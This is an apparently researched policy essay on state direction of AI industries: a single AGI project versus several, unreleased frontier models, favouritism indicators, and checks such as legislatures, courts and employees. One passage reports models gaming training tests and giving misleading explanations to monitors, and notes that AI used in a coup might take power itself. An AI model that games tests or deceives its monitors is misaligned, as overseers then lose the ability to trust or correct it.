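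Regular payments from a public AI fund would spread the income from AI, but they would not restore people's bargaining power with the government. People who live on such payments can vote against it, but they have no work or taxes to withhold from the state.

### One government project or several companies

Some proposals would merge all Western AGI development into a single project. Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares this with keeping several projects.

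A single project would concentrate power in several ways. It would have more resources than any one company has now, and no Western rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Competing companies have to sell good models to stay in business, which gives the public access to them, but a monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. A government would also be more closely involved with one project than with five, partly because a president has limited time.

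The project's founders could promise to sell its models widely and accept outside checks. Forethought considers such promises a weaker safeguard than competition, because a government can change its policy at any time, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses money.

The main argument for a single project is that it would be less rushed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first but leaves less for preventing disaster. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each can expect to lose more than it gains from building AGI. Merging some firms can therefore make everyone safer.

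More projects would also mean more chances for an accident, even if the projects weren't racing each other. If each of five projects has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent. Having several independent developers makes it harder for one group to abuse AI without opposition, but people who fear accidents more than tyranny have a good reason to prefer a single project.

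It is harder to judge whether a single project would be more secure. It could use the government's best protection, and there would be fewer separate systems to defend. But foreign spies would try harder to break in, and a very large project would have many staff and buildings to protect. Pooling all Western chips might give the United States a big enough lead over China to slow down later, or it might prompt China to pool its own.

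Leaving AI to companies also has a political drawback, since voters cannot remove a chief executive. Forethought's report on coups lists the leaders of AI projects among the greatest risks, along with heads of state and military officials. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay critical of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, if he decides the military is using it in an unauthorised war, and argues that no military could accept that.

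Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, though they call this very unclear. Their reason is that they have seen no design that would stop a single project from ignoring its own checks once it became powerful enough. They say they could be wrong if governments cannot secure several companies or regulate a race between them. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10 percent, which is lower than many others' estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept their reasoning and still want one project.

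They also think that how well a government runs or regulates the projects matters more than how many there are. State direction is one reason not to rely on the number of projects, because five companies that need the same official's permission to release a model do not provide five independent checks. OpenAI and Anthropic were competitors in June 2026, but the same administration got both to restrict their newest models.

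### Who has the strongest models now

The best current evidence on exclusive access concerns companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays a November 2026 Axios report that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Axios's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to go on training new ones at all. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859.

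The sources were anonymous, but the companies' own statements support part of the story. In August Anthropic had disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The gap was modest at that point, since the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. When OpenAI announced the broad release of Astra in September, it said that only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest hacking abilities.

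The reported reason for holding models back is that the companies cannot reliably control them, and nothing suggests that anyone is doing it to gain political power. Whatever the reason, holding models back limits who can use them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option is to offer the new abilities only through certain business, scientific and mathematical applications. The most capable systems would then remain with a few companies, and an official who wanted privileged access would need to persuade or pressure only those companies.

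According to the same reports, some models have learned to game the tests used in training, and some give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. A ruler who replaced soldiers with such systems could not be sure they would obey. But inspectors who cannot trust a model's explanations would also find it harder to detect a hidden loyalty. Forethought also warns that a coup carried out with such systems might succeed only until the systems took power themselves.

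Employees of AI companies still act as a check. Many were worried enough to talk to a journalist, which is how the public learned about the models. If AI systems did nearly all of a laboratory's research, fewer employees would know enough to raise the alarm.

### How fast institutions can change

Even a ruler with exclusive access to AI would have to replace people with it, which could take a long time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Much of the work of governing is open-ended, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

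An organisation can waste even a good AI system. In a field study described by Bullock and colleagues, a tax department used a model to find fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist. Officials still acted late and inconsistently because they had no clear procedure for following up the model's warnings. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption lags decades behind invention in uses where mistakes are dangerous.

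This is a strong reason to doubt that any government could soon do without most of its staff. But a ruler would not need to automate the whole state, only the jobs where refusal would do the most damage, such as policing and parts of the military. Armies may also automate faster than tax offices because they fear falling behind an enemy. Institutions are often slow to change because professionals object, courts intervene and officials insist on procedure. A ruler who wanted to remove these people would treat their resistance as a reason to automate their jobs first.

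Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They published this view two weeks before Axios reported on the unreleased models, so the disagreement may be partly about timing. If companies release comparable models within a few months, journalists, courts and opposition parties will have tools nearly as good as the government's. If the delay grows to several years, they will have to oversee officials whose AI systems they have never been able to examine.

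## Indicators that tell the two uses apart

Outsiders rarely see why an official chose one AI company over another. Officials who enrich their friends tend to give the same public reasons as officials who are building an industry, and economic results may not show which of the two they are doing. Juhász and colleagues argue that in simple correlations a rent-seeking government and a developmental one are "observationally equivalent". Slow growth in the supported industries, for example, could mean that the government is propping up its friends' failing companies or that it is helping industries that would otherwise have shrunk.

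Better evidence comes from how the government awards support and whether failing firms lose it, which mostly show who gains from the policy. It also comes from who can use the resulting AI and how much officials can decide without published rules, which mostly show who holds power.

### How concentrated the awards are

One measure of concentration takes each firm's share of the total support, squares it and adds up the results:

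H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If five firms each get 20 percent of the support, H is 5 × 0.2², or 0.20. If one firm gets 80 percent and four get 5 percent each, H is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05², or 0.65. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally supported firms that would give the same H, which is five for 0.20 and about one and a half for 0.65. Aghion and colleagues used 1 minus this kind of sum to measure how evenly Chinese cities spread their subsidies.

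The data come from award notices, loan registers and company filings. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, lists 39 deals in the US government's equity portfolio, worth $27.7 billion by the end of July. Intel's $8.9 billion was 32 percent of that total and alone adds 0.10 to H. If the other 38 deals were all the same size, H would be about 0.12, the value it would have if the government had divided the money evenly among eight or nine companies. The true figure is somewhat higher because the other deals differ in size. For example, The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) lists $300 million for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and $600 million for a minerals consortium.

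The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts. In June, chips accounted for 52.4 percent of the money and critical minerals for 42.5 percent, according to WTOP News' *Uncle Sam Is Buying Stocks. Should Investors Follow?* (2026). Treating the remainder as a single sector gives an H of 0.46, so the portfolio looks much more concentrated by sector than by company. Using current share prices would also distort the measure. If an analyst valued the Intel stake at its later price of $42 billion and left the other deals at cost, H would rise to at least 0.48, even though Intel had received no more money.

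Even the number of deals depends on what is counted. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) counts each company once, includes warrants the government has not used, and leaves out investments by the federal development finance agency, which Congress authorised in 2018. Hillman includes that agency's investments. No federal agency keeps a complete list, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, which relays a report by Fortune.

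A developmental government usually starts with several capable firms and gives more to those that do well. A predatory one is more likely to give most of the money to a few allies from the start. But a high H does not prove favouritism. South Korea's science ministry designed its model contest to narrow the field, so if it supports every remaining team equally, H rises from 0.20 with five teams to 0.50 with two finalists. Favouritism is also possible when H is low, for example if five firms share the money equally but all belong to the minister's friends.

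### Whether political ties win awards

Favouritism shows up more directly when connected firms get more than unconnected firms of the same quality. Economists can test for this with a simple regression, which finds the values of α, β and γ that best fit the data:

Aᵢ = α + βTᵢ + γQᵢ + εᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the support that firm i received, in millions of dollars. Tᵢ is 1 if the firm had a political tie and 0 if not. Qᵢ is the firm's quality, such as its test score, and γ is the extra support that goes with one more point of quality. α is a baseline, and εᵢ covers everything else that affected the award. β, the number of interest, is the extra support that goes with a tie among firms of equal quality. If officials ignore ties, β should be close to zero.

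The sample has to include firms that applied and got nothing. The analyst also has to decide in advance what counts as a political tie, such as a former minister on the board, a large donation, or shares owned by an official. Lobbying registers, campaign finance records and officials' financial disclosures record many of these ties.

The tie must also come before the award. Asianet Newsable reports that accounts in President Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government announced its stake. Those purchases cannot explain the original deal, but they could matter for later decisions about Intel.

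The main problem is that strong firms also acquire ties. Suppose officials ignore connections and award $2 million for each point of a firm's true quality. Successful firms can afford to hire former officials, so among firms with the same test score, the connected ones are on average 10 points better in ways the test misses, such as management. The regression will then give a β of $20 million, which could be mistaken for favouritism.

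Quality should be measured before the award, because measuring it too late causes the opposite error. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms that won police contracts went on to produce more software. If a firm run by a minister's friend gets cheap chips this year, its model will probably score well next year, and a regression that uses next year's score will make the favour look deserved.

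A more convincing test uses a change in a firm's political ties that is unrelated to its quality, as Akcigit and colleagues did with close elections in Italy. A cabinet reshuffle could also provide such a change. If a firm's support falls when its contact leaves office but its quality stays the same, the contact was probably helping it get that support.

Even then, a positive β might reflect knowledge rather than favours, because officials with the close ties that Evans described may be better at judging the firms they know. In that case, connected winners should later perform at least as well as other winners. If they consistently do worse, favouritism is more likely.

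Frontier AI offers few cases to test. The second round of the South Korean contest had only four teams, so an analyst who estimated three numbers would have one observation to spare. The Korea Herald's *Korea's sovereign AI push stumbles over 'from scratch' rule* reports that 15 candidates entered the original contest, still a small sample. In the United States, Trump has not clearly explained why some companies get equity deals and others don't, according to WTOP News. The trackers of these deals cover only companies that got one, so they include no rejected firms for comparison.

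### Whether failing firms lose support

Juhász and colleagues argue that the ultimate test is whether a government can "let losers go". It does not need to pick winners consistently. Among firms that missed a target, the share that then lost support is a simple measure of this. The data are in the agreements, evaluation results and payment records.

The rate at which firms that miss their targets lose support is most informative when calculated separately for firms with and without political ties. Suppose ten firms miss their targets and six lose support, a rate of 60 percent. If five of the ten have political ties and only one of those five loses support, the rate is 20 percent for connected firms and 100 percent for the others. Such a gap would suggest that the state enforces its targets only against firms without political ties.

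Officials can also avoid withdrawing support by setting targets that nobody can miss. If no firm in a programme fails, the firms may be excellent or the targets may be very easy, so an analyst has to compare the targets with what the firms could already do. In the Intel deal, the government gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants, but one condition seems to remain. Asianet Newsable reports that about a third of the government's shares are still in escrow until Intel makes progress on a Pentagon chip programme.

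South Korea's contest does better on this measure, since the ministry has dropped three teams. But according to The Korea Herald, the ministry had planned to eliminate only one after the first round. When it eliminated two, it opened an extra place, which Motif later won. Lee Seung-woo (2026), of the Korean news agency Newspim, reports that the ministry also plans to offer the two finalists the first chance to join its new frontier programme. This gives teams a stronger reason to do well, but it also means that any favouritism in the final round would help a team more.

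An elimination does not prove that a firm failed. A government could drop a company without political connections to look strict, or because the company threatened a favoured rival, so the score sheets matter as much as the list of eliminated firms.

### Who can use the resulting AI

The access indicator covers who can use the best model a programme has produced or approved, how long they have it before everyone else, and how far the best public model lags behind it. The data come from release notes, terms of service and lists of approved users.

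Under a broadly beneficial policy, some users get early access for a short time and for a stated purpose, such as repairing software. If officials are keeping power for themselves, the delay lasts longer than the purpose requires, or their own agencies keep a model that no outside body can examine. The 12 days between the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the administration's approval of a wide release are not alarming in themselves, but a delay that grew from one model to the next would be more worrying.

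Formal access to a model can differ greatly from practical access. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, built for the South Korean contest, is free to download, but it has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and needs several high-end GPUs to run. Lee Seung-woo reports that users complained about this. In November, LG let developers, companies and research institutes use a newer version for free on LG's computers, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). More people can use that version, but LG can withdraw it at any time, which it cannot do with a model that others have downloaded.

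The South Korean government plans to launch three free public AI services on 15 December. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the project had reached 90 percent of the performance of paid foreign services, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) compared this claim with an independent index on which the main Korean models scored 8 to 14 and the leading American model scored 66.

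The two figures measure slightly different things. The index tests individual models, while the services combine several, including a limited number of foreign ones. A service can also be useful without a frontier model. But an industry source quoted by ITHome says the claim will lack credibility until the government discloses which foreign services it used for comparison, how it tested them, and how much the result depended on foreign models.

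Wide access to a weaker model benefits the people who use it, but it reveals little about who controls frontier AI, because South Korea does not yet have a frontier model to withhold. The access indicator will become more informative if the new frontier programme succeeds. Commercial sales can mislead in a similar way. For example, some Chinese firms sold facial recognition to businesses and also helped the police contain unrest.

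### How much officials can decide without rules

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) offers a practical way to measure discretion by contrasting it with a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits, understandable outcomes and someone who answers for the decisions. Reserved discretion depends on relationships and often on politics. Both can involve the same tests and produce the same decisions, so they differ mainly in procedure.

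De Mooy proposes five questions about the review of new AI models:

1. What makes a model subject to review? A developer should be able to predict this before it finishes training the model.
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out? The developer should be free to release the model at the deadline, unless officials name a law that lets them restrict it and state their reasons.
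3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong? It should get a written explanation, a way to have the restriction lifted and an appeal to another authority.
5. What will the government tell the public, and when? At a minimum, it should publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

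A developer, a business customer and a member of Congress should all be able to answer these questions. For the American review, they can answer only part of the second. The executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, but De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it expires. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

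With small changes, the questions also apply to subsidies. An analyst can ask what makes a company eligible, when support ends, who chooses the winners, where a loser can appeal and what the public learns. The US equity portfolio does badly on most of these questions. One of its instruments, the golden share in U.S. Steel, seems to depend on one person. "We have a golden share, which I control," Trump said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration's investments in corporate stocks raise fears of 'crony capitalism'* (2026).

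More of the questions have answers in South Korea's contest, because the ministry agreed the weights for benchmarks, experts and users with the teams and then published them. At first it released only the highest and average scores in each category. After Motif objected to its elimination, the ministry published the detailed scores, which the newspaper *Seoul Shinmun* (2026) reported. SK Telecom had 70.6 points, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8. Motif came first on benchmarks and last with both experts and users. Lee Seung-woo reports that LG came last on benchmarks but first with experts and the general public.

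Even with published scoring weights, the ministry had some discretion over how to convert scores into points. One independent index was worth up to 25 points in the contest, and Motif scored 47 on it to LG's 31. As Lee reports, Motif complained that this 16-point gap shrank to about four points after conversion, which is consistent with multiplying each score by 0.25. The ministry could instead have given the top team all 25 points and the others a proportional share. Motif would then have gained about 4.5 points relative to LG, enough to overcome LG's 3.2-point lead and put LG last.

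Both formulas are defensible, and there is no evidence that the ministry chose one to help LG. The experts may also have noticed real weaknesses in Motif's model. But the choice of formula decided which company stayed in the contest, and an indicator that records only whether the weights were public would miss that. Motif also asked whether users had tested the models without knowing who made them, since LG and SK Telecom are well known.

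Limiting officials' discretion can have drawbacks. A fixed rule can become useless as AI changes, and The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) reports that Bae himself said the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". Clear published rules can also protect a government from criticism, as China's do. The indicator shows only how easily officials could favour someone, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether they did.

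### Three cases compared

In the table, "secret" marks what outsiders cannot know because the government withholds the records.

| Indicator | US model review | US equity portfolio | South Korean model contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of awards | Secret: how officials choose partners for early access | H of about 0.12 or somewhat more by company, mid-2026 | H of 0.33 with three teams, if support is equal; due to rise to 0.50 |
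| Effect of political ties | Secret: who applied and why officials refused them | Cannot be tested without data on companies turned down | Scores are public, but there are too few teams |
| Failing firms lose support | Secret: whether a partner that misuses a model loses access | Too early to judge; part of Intel's deal depends on progress | Yes, three teams are out, though the rules changed along the way |
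| Who can use the AI | Selected organisations first, the public later | Little evidence, since most deals are with suppliers | Free public access, but to models well behind the frontier |
| Discretion | High: secret framework and classified threshold | High: private deals and no clear selection criteria | Moderate: published weights, but expert marks and changing rules |

The South Korean contest looks most like developmental policy on these indicators, mainly because powerful companies have lost their places in it and partly because the ministry released more information. Missing information should never count as a pass, because a contest can look worse when its officials publish their mistakes than when they hide them.

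Hidden records do not prove abuse. Suppose 20 percent of programmes favour friends of the government, and officials hide the records of 80 percent of those programmes and 40 percent of the honest ones. Of the programmes with hidden records, one third would then involve favouritism and two thirds would be honest. Secrecy would still be a reason to look harder, because favouritism would be more common among them than among all programmes.

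The case for keeping test questions secret hardly applies to the number of models the government has reviewed or the types of organisation that may apply for early access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership in the early-access programme as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. As demand for places grows, favourable treatment in awarding them becomes more valuable, and public criteria would become more useful.

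### What the indicators can miss

An economy can grow while power stays concentrated, as South Korea's did under Park Chung Hee. So combining the indicators into a single score would be a mistake, because good results on awards and withdrawals could hide one office's control of the strongest models.

Developmental and predatory programmes also look alike early on, since both may begin by giving a few unproven companies a lot of money. They can't treat failing firms differently until a target falls due. The South Korean ministry made its first cuts about five months after choosing the teams, whereas a chip factory may take years to show results. Until then, the best evidence is in the original agreement, which should state the target, the deadline and who measures success.

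A favourable reading can also go out of date after an election, because a president who never misuses the shares still leaves them to a successor who might. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, as saying that stakes in the AI supply chain could be "an important point of leverage for a future president of either party".

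Officials who know how outsiders will judge them can improve their score on an indicator without changing what they do. If the firm with 80 percent of the support divides itself into four subsidiaries with 20 percent each, H falls from 0.65 to 0.17, although the same owners get the same money. Grouping firms by their ultimate owner would prevent this. Officials can also write criteria that only one company meets and then publish them, which would satisfy a rule that criteria must be public.

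Counting external auditors can be similarly misleading. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies in its AI accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The count would soon show an improvement, but these auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' models, so they will not reveal how officials choose who gets early access.

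Companies can game the measures too. In July, an American data firm approached teams in the South Korean contest with material it said could raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to Seo (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. The ministry said the organisation behind the independent index had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (tuning a model so closely to a test that it does worse elsewhere). Critics replied that the organisation sees only a model's answers, so it cannot tell how a company trained the model.

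Experts Seo consulted in September suggested using several benchmarks and replacing users' impressions with figures that others can reproduce, such as response time and running cost. They also wanted evaluators to record the exact model version they tested. One expert would limit any single foreign index to 20 or 30 percent of the marks, so that public money is not spent on raising a model's rank on a foreign leaderboard.

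These changes would make cheating harder, but companies and officials would adapt to new measures too. The hardest indicator to fake is probably a well-connected firm losing support, because officials have to hurt an ally to produce it, but analysts should still check whether the firm soon wins a place in another programme, as Naver did.

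## Checks that limit a directing state

Indicators of favouritism help only if some person or body can act on them and withstand the government's displeasure. Rulers usually resist giving anyone such independence, though some have gained a great deal by accepting it.

### Why a ruler may gain from being bound

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how the Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England borrowed under threat when they were short of money. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, but the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. The Stuarts also sold monopolies over existing trades and dismissed judges who ruled against them. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety.

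North and Weingast think a ruler's record of keeping promises is often not enough to earn lenders' trust, because a king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about the loans he will want in ten years. Lenders need a credible commitment, meaning a promise the ruler cannot easily break. After the revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit the Crown's spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The Crown's opponents had already removed two kings, so the new monarchs had reason to respect these limits.

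Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 (under 3 percent of national income) to nearly £17 million in 1697 (about 40 percent). The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. William had less personal power than his predecessors but could pay for a much larger war.

A government that wants data centres can gain in the same way. In the earlier example, a company refused to build because it saw a 20 percent chance that the government would raise its take. If independent courts cut that chance to 5 percent, the company would expect to gain $70 million instead of losing $20 million, so it would build and the government would collect its tax.

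Historians disagree about how much 1688 changed. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) cites several studies that find no sharp break in interest rates or the security of property. Cox still considers the revolution a turning point, mainly because Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods.

The lesson of the English case is also narrower than it seems, because Parliament represented wealthy people and protected them. A modern government could likewise bind itself to treat AI investors fairly while remaining free to use AI against everyone else. A ruler who can pay for a programme without outside lenders has less reason to accept any limits.

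The main checks on a government that directs an AI industry differ in what they bring to light, what they can stop and how quickly they work:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can stop | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Documents and testimony, if the majority wants them | New spending, and old powers if it can pass a law | Months |
| Courts | Evidence in cases that someone brings | Unlawful orders | Weeks for a temporary ruling, often years for a final one |
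| Auditors and inspectors | Internal records | Nothing directly | Months, usually afterwards |
| Rival AI firms | Weaknesses in one another's models | Exclusive access, if they sell to others | Days to months |
| Open-weight models | Whatever their users investigate | Recall of the published version | Immediate |
| Investors | Risks that affect profits | New investment | Minutes to years |
| Employees | The work they do | Work that needs them | Immediate |
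| US states | Companies' safety plans and accidents | Unsafe models, if state law allows it | Days to months |
| Foreign governments | Whatever partners share with them | Their own cooperation | Days to years |

### Control over money

Cox measures how tightly Parliament held the Crown with a formula:

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

T is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end, n is the number of years before it could do so, and P is the revenue the Crown would keep. The discount rate, r, makes a distant threat count for less than a near one. The formula gives 7 percent for James II, who received most of his revenue for life. It gives 69 percent for William, who was granted the customs twice for six months and then for a year. Parliament also granted more money once it could later withdraw it. Tax receipts had averaged £1.53 million a year in the two decades before the revolution, and by 1700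 they had tripled.

The formula also applies to an AI programme. If a programme receives $10 billion a year and the legislature must renew all of it next year, the result is 91 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent. If the legislature commits the money for five years, the result falls to 62 percent. If the programme also earns $30 billion a year from shares and licence fees that the legislature cannot touch, the result is 23 percent even with yearly renewal. A public stake in AI companies can therefore weaken the legislature if the executive controls the income. Charles I came close to this position in the 1630s, when he collected customs duties without Parliament's consent and almost balanced his budget.

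The US Congress has a regular opportunity to set conditions, because it has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that adding a provision to one of these bills is easier than passing a separate law. Congress could add many such provisions, including rules for autonomous weapons, which are now governed only by a Defense Department directive that officials could rescind at any time.

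Congress's control over spending does little to limit officials when they can reuse money it has already approved, as in the Intel deal, or powers it has already granted, as in the Fable shutdown. To take such a power back, Congress has to pass a new law, and if the president vetoes it, two thirds of both houses must vote to override the veto.

### Inquiries into government shareholdings

Legislators can investigate without passing a law, but usually only if they have a majority. In 2025 Republicans on the House Oversight Committee blocked a Democratic attempt to subpoena Elon Musk, then a presidential adviser, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats seek to probe Musk conflicts and DOGE firings*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027.

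The government's shareholdings are a likely target of scrutiny. CBS News reports that Democrats have already asked for documents about stakes in three minerals companies, including MP Materials. They want to know what prevents government ownership from influencing permits, and what happens to public money if the investments fail.

Representative Jamie Raskin, the incoming chair of the House Judiciary Committee, is investigating 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The Los Angeles Times' *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm* (2026) reports that Raskin asked four companies for two years of their communications with the firm. One of them, the defence contractor Hadrian, won its first federal contracts in March 2026, after 1789 had invested in it. The contracts, with the Army and Navy, were worth nearly $1 billion.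 Trump Jr. and the firm deny any wrongdoing, and its lawyers say its investment strategy predates the administration. The timing proves little, since some companies in a defence fund's portfolio are likely to win contracts. Private messages could settle the matter, but outsiders rarely see them unless someone has the power to demand them.

On 20 November, Trump made such messages harder for Congress to get. Executive Order 14438 requires federal contractors, including any AI company that sells to the federal government, to tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that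 disobey, or barring those companies from future work.

Such a company could be punished whether it answers Congress or refuses. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* explains that refusing a subpoena can lead to contempt proceedings, from which the order does not protect companies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. She said elsewhere that whistleblower law does not protect a contractor from losing its contracts for answering Congress.

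The administration argues that officials cannot work closely with contractors if their confidential exchanges may reach Congress. Some advice to a president needs to stay private, but in August the Justice Department's own lawyers concluded that privilege covers an outside adviser's communication only if it is confidential, involves the president or his direct advisers, and concerns a presidential decision. A company's emails with a purchasing office would rarely qualify.

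Even if courts reject the order, it could cause long delays. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the executive branch to review a request. A new House majority is guaranteed only two years. If a committee needs three rounds of documents and each review takes four months, the reviews take up half of that time.

### Courts, auditors and prosecutors

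Courts can act faster than legislators. Anthropic won a preliminary ruling in California within a month of the government declaring it a supply-chain risk. But courts can act only if someone sues, and companies that have accepted a deal with the government rarely sue.

A government may also have several laws to choose from, as the split rulings on Anthropic showed. If it can defend an order on three legal grounds, and each independently has a 40 percent chance of surviving in court, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. Ordinary courts often ruled against the Stuarts, who had the cruder option of taking a dispute to the Star Chamber, a higher court on their side.

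Auditors and inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, can read records that no judge or legislator knows to ask for. They can't block a decision, so their findings matter only if someone else acts on them. Cox argues that Parliament's new audits would have been wasted without the power to cut off the king's money. Inspectors are also vulnerable if the president can dismiss them. After the Trump administration fired a number of inspectors general, House Democrats demanded records on whether it had notified Congress as the law requires.

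Checks of this kind worked in the case of Indonesia's temporary national data centre. Investigators exposed the officials who had rigged the tender in favour of a subsidiary of the telecoms group Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, and the officials were held accountable. The exposure came too late to prevent a loss of $8 million to $9 million, though it may deter other officials. The scheme involved only a small group misusing one project, and prosecutors would find it much harder to pursue a scheme that benefited the people who appoint them.

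### Secrecy and national security

These checks are weakest where governments use AI for war, intelligence and surveillance. Much of this work is classified, and legislators often lack access to it and the expertise to understand it. The company supplying the model may also know little about how it is used because, according to Forethought, such contracts often forbid the company to keep data from the government's use. If an agency uses the model unlawfully, the agency may hold the only evidence.

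Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in April when it refused to suspend the order against Anthropic. Officials usually know more about a threat than judges do, and a mistaken ruling could lead to deaths. But deference also encourages officials to present ordinary disputes as security matters. A judge can limit this without taking over military decisions, for example by examining the evidence in private and asking whether a narrower order would be enough.

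The Federation of American Scientists proposes that outside research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the classified standards in the American review of new models. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from AI developers. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which also contains the agency that sets the threshold for review. They would probably be better at catching that agency's technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure from the department.

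### Rival companies and open-weight models

A government cannot easily keep an AI capability to itself if several companies sell it. The government's critics can buy a comparable model, and rival developers have the expertise and motive to find faults in one another's systems. This check weakens when all the companies depend on the same officials for chips or permission to release models, as it did in June 2026.

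Having more suppliers makes AI harder to monopolise, but it can also make it easier for a government to get around a refusal, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. If two companies could do a job and each independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing, there is a 49 percent chance that both refuse. With five such companies, the chance that all of them refuse falls to 17 percent.

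Open-weight models avoid part of this problem. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and no official can recall copies people have already downloaded. An opposition party or a newspaper could still use such a model to search government records if every American company refused to serve it.

Open models remain a check on the state only if developers keep publishing new ones, because published models soon fall behind. If developers stop, or a government forbids them to publish, the old copies become less and less useful for overseeing officials who have better systems. Large models also need expensive chips, and governments control who may buy some of those. And if most good open models come from China, people who use them to escape another government's control may come to depend on what the Chinese government allows.

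### Investors and employees

Investors can sell their shares or refuse to fund a project long before a court rules. That gives them some power over a government that wants private money, as English lenders had over the Stuarts. But they mainly want predictable treatment for themselves, and Nvidia's share price jumped when its board gave in to President Trump. Investors therefore protect better against a government that seizes a company's property than against one that does the company favours.

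Employees can stop work that depends on them by refusing to do it. When the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. The National Assembly voted down the declaration within hours, so soldiers' reluctance can matter even if it only gives another institution time to act.

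AI company employees have so far been better at raising the alarm than at stopping development. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans". Later that month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered new safety proposals, though he was also responding to cyberattacks by AI agents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Some Anthropic staff asked whether the company should stop training better models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

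Forethought suggests that AI researchers sign individual pledges not to work on certain uses. Skilled researchers are expensive to replace, so companies would have to take a large group seriously. Forethought's model is the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 with the help of people who had worked on the atomic bomb. The Federation supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. A pledge becomes weaker as AI takes over the researchers' work, so it is probably best to organise one before that happens.

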